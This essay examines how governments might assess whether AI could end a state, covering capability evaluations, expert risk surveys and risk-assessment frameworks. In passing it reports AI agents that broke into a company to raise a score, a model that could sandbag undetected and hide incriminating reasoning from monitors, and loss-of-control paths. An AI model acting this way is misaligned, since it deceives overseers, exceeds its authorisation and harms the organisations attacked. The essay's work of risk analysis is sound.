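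Motives matter when readers have to take somebody's word for something, so they count for more against Gladstone, which relies on what insiders said in private, than against *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose six steps anyone can examine without trusting Wang or Schmidt. A motive does not refute an argument, however, and Klippenstein noted that the critics have motives too.

Even for Gladstone, the commercial explanation applies to only some of the witnesses. Employees have no obvious gain from telling outsiders that their own employer neglects safety, as they do in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). The 1,300 people who asked in July 2026 for ways to slow down automated AI development were, if anything, arguing against their financial interests.

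The other half of the charge is that the reports' premises are speculative. LeCun has argued that nobody yet knows how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. His second point is partly right. The July agents showed no hostility, but they still broke into a company to get a better score. The point also doesn't apply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, where it is governments that want to dominate. His first point applies to both reports, because if superintelligence is impossible or many decades away, there is no monopoly to fear and no AGI that could escape. Gladstone acknowledged that rules based on a mistaken timetable could be harmful.

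David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave a mixed verdict on Gladstone's report in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). "Certainly there's a lot of hype," he said, but he also saw many real threats. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly warn that AI companies may exaggerate their progress, but note that timescales like those the companies predict are plausible according to prediction markets, independent experts and former insiders.

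## Model evaluations and expert probabilities as evidence

Gladstone relied heavily on what insiders told it in private. Since then, AI companies have published detailed tests of what their models can do, and researchers have asked thousands of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can check both kinds of evidence more easily than a private interview. But neither kind measures the danger to a particular country, because the tests measure a model's abilities and the surveys measure beliefs about the future of humanity.

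### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a specific task. Testers give the model a goal, tools and a limit on time or computing power, then score the result by a fixed rule. When the subject is dangerous, they often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

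Failure on such a test is weaker evidence than success. A model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts, or it might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

High scores can also mislead. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff.

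Developers attach consequences to these results through capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help
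- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

Crossing the threshold requires OpenAI to have safeguards that it believes "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as before release, but doesn't require it to stop. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient after advice from an internal safety group. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two that the company had updated since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

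### Why OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. It had warned that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September 2026 it designated Astra its first Critical model. It released Astra two days later, with restrictions on advanced cyber work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long tests of the model that provide some of the strongest evidence. OpenAI's security specialists supervised both tests but gave Astra no ideas. In one test, the card reports, Astra broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the protections in the public one, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In the other test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

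Astra also did much better on several collections of shorter tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Breaking through single layers of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

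The security company Irregular ran the first two tests. It saw no attack succeed against a fully hardened target (one with every available protection in place), and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so a sceptic could argue that Astra had not clearly met it. The designation is still reasonable as a precaution, because a developer that waited for proof would apply its safeguards too late.

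A model rated Critical would also be far from able to end a state. OpenAI planned its safeguards around catastrophes such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disrupted critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems costing billions of dollars. Any of these could be a national emergency, but a $10 billion loss would be a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold for global catastrophe in RAND's 2024 study.

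OpenAI's safeguards address misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI has other filters for the requests that Astra does not refuse. To test unauthorised action, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July attack, with hard tasks and a tempting shortcut through the surrounding security systems. Sol tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

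That improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI changed its system card on 9 September to emphasise that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information there. METR and Redwood relied on the July agents' chains of thought to work out their goals, so investigators of a future attack may have less evidence.

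### What Anthropic means by "low" risk

A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold for weapons, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to new weapons of that kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, places the model above the first threshold and below the second.

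The first half of that judgement is partly a precaution. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model of similar ability released three weeks earlier, Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. The company treats its strongest models as if they pass it, and applies filters, access controls and protection against theft.

For the second half, Anthropic relied largely on human judgement. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and rarely produced new ideas, and people without deep knowledge tended to miss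 its mistakes. Because there were only three chemists, replacing one of them could have changed the chemistry results considerably.

OpenAI's tests for the equivalent biological threshold give a similar result. In several, a model must predict the outcomes of unpublished laboratory experiments. On one, about how small changes affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a provisional pass mark of 0.60. That pass mark is a judgment OpenAI made after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI acknowledges that choosing it was difficult.

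A third threshold is the most relevant to a state's survival. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power, including weapons and AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried about this mechanism. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would expect AI to have caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development, which it has not seen. It also judges that Opus 5.5 is still far from being able to replace its researchers. This is fairly reassuring about the situation in September 2026, but a rival could cross the same threshold without publishing anything.

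Anthropic separately rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is concerned that a widely trusted system might covertly act in ways that irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described this risk as "very low" for its leading public model. By September the rating was "low", and it remained "low" for Opus 5.5.

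Anthropic says it raised the rating because it became less certain after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Earlier tests had not led Anthropic to expect this behavior, which is a good reason to treat "low" as provisional. The word is also hard to use in a national assessment because, unlike the terms American intelligence analysts use, it has no stated probability. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 50, and another 1 in 5,000.

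The rating rests on three claims in Anthropic's risk report: its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists. Three moderately reliable claims would together make a strong case if they were independent. These are not fully independent, because a model that recognised when it was being tested could distort the evidence for the first two. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness as a limitation. It also found Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it regards as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

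### A trial with laboratory novices

All of these tests compare models with each other or with experts. A trial published in February 2026 instead tested whether people do better with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models from mid-2025 or ordinary internet resources. The participants then attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

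The main measure was how many people completed the core of the work. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). AI had no detectable benefit on this measure, although the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

This result contrasts sharply with the models' written scores. In OpenAI's test of finding the fault in a failed experiment, Astra scored 48 per cent, above the 36 per cent that marked the 80th percentile among 12 experts. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than twice the experts' average of 0.22. The scores of a model working alone don't measure whether a novice in a laboratory can notice that something has gone wrong, ask a useful question about it and do the next step by hand.

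The trial isn't strong evidence that AI gives no help. So few participants in either group succeeded that chance could hide a real effect. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or cutting it to almost nothing. The models were also more than a year old by September 2026. In a more recent exercise, Anthropic had small teams of biologists and AI specialists use Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that newer models could be more helpful, to attackers as well as defenders. But the exercise had no comparison group without AI, and a plan on paper requires no laboratory skill.

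### From a model's ability to a country's survival

The same AI model can pose very different levels of danger to two countries, even if its test result applies equally to both. Suppose both countries depend on the same kind of software to run their power grids, and a new model breaks into it in six out of ten test attempts. One country can restore electricity in two days and keeps paper records of who owns what. The other would need six weeks and has no spare equipment or food reserves.

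An evaluation therefore informs only the part of RAND's formula that concerns an attacker's capability. It leaves at least four other matters unmeasured:

- **Access.** Most of the strongest results come from models without their public safeguards. An outsider would have to defeat those safeguards, steal the model, or wait for a similar one that anyone can download.
- **Defences.** Real organisations have staff who notice intruders and lock them out. Test systems often do not.
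- **Scale.** Breaking into one system is different from disabling thousands at once, and a state can usually survive the loss of one.
- **Recovery.** Whether damage ends a state depends on how fast people can repair it, which has little to do with the model.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 runs. No earlier model had finished it. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result shows that a model can carry out a long attack when nobody resists, which is worrying for small organisations with weak security, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could do the same to a defended military network.

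Tests can also understate the danger. Most evaluations examine a single model working alone, unlike the July agents. The cost of attacks is also falling. Irregular estimated that a successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, although the two models had the same price per unit of text. An attacker with a fixed budget could then make about three times as many successful attacks.

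The ability to find software flaws also helps defenders. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws Astra found so that the software's makers could fix them, and OpenAI plans to widen access for people who protect systems. As models improve, a country might become safer if its engineers repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, but probably not if it relies on old equipment that nobody updates. Capability tests cannot distinguish these cases because they do not measure how quickly a country repairs its systems.

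### What experts believe

Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying people about catastrophe directly. The best-known such survey is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and published in 2023. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in particular dangers. Over several months they made forecasts on their own, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. RAND's team used the tournament's figures on nuclear war.

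The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause each by 2100:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, even though each group had heard the other's best case, so bringing good forecasters together may not produce a reliable estimate. The superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record on questions that resolve in 2100. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Their median dates for an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 2030 or later, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. That error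 suggests their forecasts are out of date, but it does not show which group was closer on extinction, because someone could expect rapid progress and still think it would be safe.

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group of respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its median answer was 5 per cent. A second group was asked about the same outcome within the next hundred years, and its median was also 5 per cent. A third group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome. Its median was 10 per cent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

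Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a change of wording that should have lowered the answer doubled it. Many respondents were probably using a round number to express how worried they were, so "5 per cent" deserves less weight than a calculated figure.

One way to get more considered estimates is a Delphi study, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues used this method with 272 experts in a 2026 study of the risks from AI. The method can correct careless answers and reveal arguments that some participants had missed. But experts may also end up agreeing because they are reluctant to stand out, or because they have read the same material, a problem that also weakened Gladstone's interviews as evidence.

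Individual employees have offered much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Two weeks after that article was published, Anthropic again called the misalignment risk of its newest model "low". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was rating existing models, while Hubinger was forecasting a decade that will probably include far more capable ones from many developers. Ministers who heard only one of the statements would form very different impressions depending on which one it was.

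None of these surveys asked whether AI would end a particular state. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe would exclude the death of everyone in any one country except India or China, much as RAND's threshold excludes the loss of smaller states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar threshold of about 10 per cent of the world's people, though it includes those affected as well as those killed. It also counts the crippling of one nation's financial systems, and the failure of democratic institutions, among disasters from which humanity could recover, although the country concerned might not.

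The surveys support only a lower bound on the risk to a given state. Human extinction would end every state, so AI must be at least as likely to end any one state as to end humanity. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 should therefore put the risk to France or Japan at least that high. The additional risk depends on conquest, collapse and coups, which the forecasters did not consider.

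### Converting long-run chances to yearly ones

National assessments usually cover a few years, but most of these forecasts cover a century or so. Converting between them is simple if the yearly chance, *p*, is constant, because the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1 per cent chance over 75 years, (1 − *p*)⁷⁵ must equal 0.99, so *p* is about 0.000134, or 1 in 7,500 a year. The likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 a year that Mengesha and colleagues attribute to British officials corresponds to about 0.075 per cent over 75 years.

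| Estimate | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | More than 1 in 95 |
| AI specialists: 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,500 |
| The reported British floor | 1 in 100,000 |

Even the estimate from the superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, is about five times the floor. Officials who left AI out of an assessment because the threat was too unlikely would have to believe that AI was considerably safer than the superforecasters did.

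A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI, though a reasonable one for asteroids, which are as likely to strike in one century as in another. It would probably be very hard for today's models to cause a global catastrophe, but it may not be for later ones. The danger might be greatest during the years in which AI first surpasses people, then fall if people learn to control it reliably. The three invented patterns below each produce a total chance of about 1 per cent over 75 years.

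| Pattern | Chance in the first five years | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year | 0.07% | 1 in 7,500 |
| All the risk in the first ten years | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All the risk in years 11 to 20 | None | 1 in 1,000 |

On the British scale for accidents, the first pattern would score 1 out of 5 for likelihood and the second would score 2. The third would be absent from a five-year assessment, although its worst years would be as dangerous as those in the second. Early preparation would be most useful in the third pattern, since the government would have ten years to act. Converting a long-run forecast to a yearly average removes these differences, and readers cannot recover them if the forecaster gives only a total for the century.

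### Whether such numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. AI has never ended a state or a species, and no accepted theory predicts when it would. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments to treat one person's judgement as evidence that should bind everybody else.

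Critics are right that these figures are not measurements. The tournament's two groups gave extinction estimates that differed by a factor of eight, and rephrasing the question can double an estimate. Printing such a number beside the measured frequency of floods would suggest a precision it doesn't have.

The usual reply is that a government relies on an implicit estimate of the risk even if it declines to give one. Suppose a precaution would cost £100 million a year and cut the yearly risk that AI ends the country by a tenth. Ministers decide that avoiding such an outcome is worth £10 trillion, which is a value judgement they would have to defend. The precaution is worth buying if the yearly risk is above 1 in 10,000, because a tenth of that risk multiplied by £10 trillion is £100 million. Ministers who refuse to estimate the risk, and so don't buy the precaution, are acting as if it were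 below 1 in 10,000 without having to justify that figure.

The argument that every choice implies some probability is convincing about decisions, but it does not show that a survey's probability is accurate. Ministers might also turn down the precaution because they doubt it would work, rather than because they think the threat is unlikely.

In the example, the surveys would help with some decisions but not others. Taken as constant yearly rates, the AI specialists' estimate of 1 in 2,600 would favour the precaution and the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,500 would not, so the minister would have to look into why they disagree. If an equally effective precaution cost £10 million, a risk of only 1 in 100,000 a year would justify it. Both estimates are well above that, so the minister could go ahead without knowing which group was right.

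## What a rigorous national assessment of AI would contain

The survey groups' estimates of the chance of extinction this century differ by a factor of eight, but a single figure doesn't show which events each group thought unlikely. A national assessment could show this by splitting the question into steps that people can check and dispute separately. The American, British and Canadian governments have each done parts of this work, but none seems to have published an AI assessment that does all of it.

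### Whose survival, and by when

Assessors should begin by stating what might end, and give separate verdicts on the state's independence, its constitutional order and its population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly separates human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and points out that escaping one does not mean escaping the others. Sienicki and Sienicki think a civilisation can recover without rebuilding its old institutions. Whether a state has survived depends on which of the three is being judged, because a country that recovered under a new constitution would have kept its independence but lost its old constitutional order.

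An assessment's time horizon should depend on how long preparations take. If a country needs eight years to replace vulnerable equipment in its power grid, warnings from an assessment that covers only the next two years will always come too late. Assessors could give a separate judgement for each of several periods, such as one, five and twenty years.

### Five paths

AI could end a state in several ways that have little in common. For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control separately. It describes each danger as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An assessment of national survival has to go further, because a state can survive mass death. The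 table applies the same four questions to each of five paths.

| Path | Capability it needs | Access it needs | Defences that must fail | Recovery that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI that greatly increases the damage an attacker can do | The attacker obtains the model | The developer's safeguards and the target's security | Repair of essential services |
| Loss of control | AI that acts for long periods and withstands attempts to stop it | Connections to systems the country relies on | Monitoring, isolation and shutdown | Rebuilding without those systems |
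| A rival state's advantage | AI that gives its owner decisive power | The rival has it and this country does not | Deterrence, alliances and treaties | Catching up, or regaining independence later |
| Concentration of power at home | AI that can replace the people a ruler depends on | A small group controls the model | Courts, elections and officials who refuse orders | Removal of the group by citizens |
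| Gradual erosion | AI good enough that people hand decisions to it | Wide use in government and business | Human checks on those decisions | Taking the decisions back |

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not support the whole path. A hacking test, for example, is evidence only about capability. Blocking an essential step makes that path less dangerous, but assessors still have to look for other paths and for weaknesses that several paths share.

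Gradual erosion may never involve an emergency. Assessors could examine this path by asking which decisions a government could still take back, and how quickly.

### Grading the evidence

Each step also needs a grade for its evidence, and a path should be graded no higher than its weakest step. The scale would separate what has happened in the real world, what researchers have shown in tests, what rests on theoretical argument, and what is a guess. On the loss-of-control path, the attack on Hugging Face provides real-world evidence for the early steps, but the last step, a country's failure to recover, is still a guess, so the whole path would be graded as a guess.

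As in American intelligence reports, assessors should keep this grade separate from the likelihood.

### What probabilistic risk assessment adds

Engineers quantify such chains of events using a standard method called probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. In nuclear power, analysts use it to work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor's core, and then add safeguards where they would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method for AI systems that can do many kinds of task.

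Assessors start with a systematic search for dangers. They go through what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach and which parts of society it might harm. For each one, they imagine it as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm would be possible. They also consider harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something people do not want, and from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. The July agents combined the two, since their break-ins were skilled but their judgement was poor.

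Next, assessors trace how each danger could spread. They can work forwards from one of the system's abilities or backwards from a disaster. Working backwards is probably better for a national assessment, because a state can end in only a few ways, far fewer than the ways AI can go wrong.

Finally, they estimate the chance of each step and combine the estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version:

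P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands. They also record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the answer would change if an important assumption were wrong. If testers get past a model's safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for example, that figure is partial evidence about one step in the scenario, and the assessor has to explain how closely the test resembled the scenario.

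The framework would need changes before a government could use it to assess national survival. It assesses a particular AI system, whereas a country faces many, including foreign ones. Its severity scale is also global, with level 4 starting at 40,000 deaths, level 5 at 3.5 million and level 6 at 500 million. A disaster that killed everyone in Estonia, roughly 1.4 million people, would reach only level 4, which the framework also illustrates with Brexit. A national scale would have to measure the share of the population lost and whether the state could still govern itself.

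The scoring rules create another difficulty. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework uses the highest well-justified estimate, and its summary reports the highest risk across the scenarios. This caution makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model. But if officials scored AI by the highest estimate and floods by the middle one, AI would look worse by comparison than it should. Reporting only the highest risk can also hide how smaller risks add up. Ten independent paths with a 1 per cent chance each would together have a chance of nearly 10 per cent, but the summary would report 1 per cent.

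### Where the numbers are guesses

Reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways its assessors never considered. Assessors can consult tests or past incidents for some steps, but they have to rely largely on judgement to estimate the chance that somebody will misuse a future model or that a whole country will fail to recover.

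Wisakanto and colleagues accept that another team might not reproduce the same figures and that it is very hard to validate an estimate for something that has never happened. They also warn that assessors may become anchored on the examples they are given and miss more unusual dangers. When they published the framework, users were only starting to test an early version of its workbook, so there was little evidence about how closely two teams would agree.

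They defend rough estimates by arguing that a documented guess is easier to criticise than a word such as "plausible". That argument is persuasive as long as each number is presented with the reasons for it.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented and cover a single year. The example splits the harm in the three-step formula into a failure of defences and a failure to recover, because a state whose defences fail can still survive.

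| Step, assuming that all earlier steps have happened | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable enough system exists | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Somebody turns it to serious harm, or it turns to serious harm itself | 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Defences fail | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The state cannot recover | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| **All four** | **0.00075%** | **6.75%** | **9,000** |

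The result lies between about 1 in 133,000 and 1 in 15 a year, a range that would cover every likelihood score from 1 to 5 on the British scale for accidents. This makes it close to useless as an estimate of how likely AI is to end the state.

It can still show a decision-maker where research would help most. The second step is the most uncertain. If researchers could narrow its estimate to between 0.05 and 0.15, the overall ratio would fall from 9,000 to 900. Knowing for certain that a capable system existed would reduce the ratio only to 3,000. Money spent on predicting when advanced AI will arrive might therefore do more good if spent on studying how such systems behave and who would misuse them.

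The chain can also help a minister choose between precautions. Suppose that, for the same price, one measure would halve the chance that the state cannot recover and another would cut by a fifth the chance that defences fail. The first is the better purchase across the whole range, provided that neither measure affects the other steps.

As with the survey estimates, a cheap enough precaution is worth buying wherever in the range the true risk lies. If the state's survival is again valued at £10 trillion, a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth £7.5 million a year even at the bottom of the range.

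The most common mistake with such a chain is to treat the steps as unrelated. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Defences might fail against 5 per cent of ordinary attacks but against half of those by a highly capable AI, so an assessor who used the 5 per cent figure would understate the risk tenfold. An attack that had defeated the country's defences might also have damaged the communications that repair crews needed, making recovery less likely.

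The two ends of the range combine all the lowest figures or all the highest, which would be unlikely if errors in the four estimates were unrelated. On that assumption, a rough calculation that treats every value within each range as equally plausible on a logarithmic scale puts nine in ten results between about 0.007 and 0.7 per cent. But the errors are probably related. Someone with great faith in the government will tend to choose low figures for both the chance that defences fail and the chance that recovery fails. Assessors should therefore be wary of reporting the narrower range.

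This chain also merges misuse with loss of control to keep the example short. A real assessment should separate them, because each calls for different defences. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal equation, because which ones matter varies from path to path. For gradual erosion, there may be no moment when anyone could say the defences had failed.

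### Observations that would change the judgement

An assessment is of little use if no evidence could change it. The Federation of American Scientists' policymaker briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, recommends asking anyone who proposes an AI policy what evidence would change their mind and whether it is likely to arrive in time to act on it. The briefing also suggests tracking a few indicators, including how quickly AI is spreading, how long it can work alone and how much AI research it does, and linking them to decisions.

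The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants also thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic danger. They preferred signs such as AI automating a large part of research or making a real contribution to military decisions.

These indicators mostly describe the technology. A national assessment also needs some that describe the country, as in these suggestions:

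| Observation | Path | Effect on the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents keep running despite a determined attempt to stop them | Loss of control | Raises it |
| Engineers restart a regional power grid in an exercise without using AI | Misuse; loss of control | Lowers it |
| A rival's AI doubles the speed of its weapons research | A rival state's advantage | Raises it |
| A government replaces officials who refused an unlawful order with AI | Concentration of power at home | Raises it |
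| Departments show that staff can take over from AI within days | Gradual erosion | Lowers it |

Assessors should write down beforehand how much each possible observation would change their estimates. After a surprising event, people can easily explain why it was not so surprising or did not count. For example, a team might have written in 2025 that it would double its estimate for the second step if agents attacked an outside company without authorisation. When this happened in July 2026, the team would have had to double its estimate or explain publicly why it had not.

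### Challenge and revision

Outsiders should make their own estimates before they see the official ones, since people tend to stay close to the first number they hear. Wisakanto and colleagues use a version of this within a team, where assessors estimate independently and then compare their reasoning wherever their answers are far apart. They don't have to agree, and a government could publish the remaining disagreement, which would give ministers more information than an average.

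The assessment also needs an expiry date and a named person responsible for the next one. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews, with extra ones after a major model update or when someone discovers a new way to exploit a system. AI can change a lot in a year, so reviewing every six months might be reasonable.

An old assessment can shape policy for years if it isn't regularly revised. In the mid-2000s the US government wrote 15 disaster scenarios and used them to list the abilities the country would need. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the list, and that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

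### Planning without a probability

In capability-based planning, planners imagine many emergencies, ask what the government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritise abilities that help in many of them or protect cheaply against the worst. American defence planners have used this method for decades to deal with deep uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI in a pilot published in August 2026.

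The paper covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber attacks. For each, it sets three questions, called axes, with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations. In the cyber scenarios, the questions are whether anybody intends the harm, whether the capability is in few hands or many, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and, where more than one did, chose the more severe. This makes it harder for planners to fill the list with versions of the emergency they already fear. The paper gives the total number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

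The team then listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI system. A rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, known as gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores each capability's effectiveness and side effects, both on a three-point scale. Instead of calculating an overall score, a government chooses a decision rule that reflects its priorities and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes.

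| Decision rule | What a capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Pass the load-bearing test in a scenario rated existential |

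Suppose closing a group of data centres were the only way to end a crisis, but would also do lasting damage to hospitals. Closing them would pass the load-bearing rule but fail the no-regret rule. An average score would hide this conflict from the minister deciding whether to close them.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but seldom ended a crisis by itself. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployment led with 32 per cent.

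Loss of control looked the hardest to handle. Some of those scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with only half of them might be little better off than one with none. The team estimated the gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber attacks. The last two gaps were probably smaller because health and security agencies already do similar work.

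One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability. The team suggests that its list may have a gap, or that an emergency response cannot solve the problem. The second explanation seems likely for any danger that comes from one actor's lasting advantage, because the contest would be over by the time there was an emergency.

These results illustrate the method and are not reliable findings. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with no more than two ratings for each, and nobody has checked those ratings against a wider panel of experts or a real crisis. The team also tried using AI models as raters, but says their ratings would first need validating against experts' judgements. A full set of ratings would require up to 9,100 answers from each rater (five for each of 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios). The definition of a necessary capability may also inflate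 the figure of 12 out of 13, because it includes anything that another necessary one depends on.

Some of the method's limits would remain even with more raters. It identifies what a government would need, but not what any particular government already has or when it should start paying for the rest. The team also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger, so few of them cover gradual erosion.

### Whether this avoids the question

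A sceptical finance minister could object that none of this establishes how large the threat is. Planners can also list what a government would need during an alien invasion, but a long list would not make an invasion more likely. AI measures compete with hospitals and flood defences for money, and ranking the measures against each other cannot show whether any of them deserves it.

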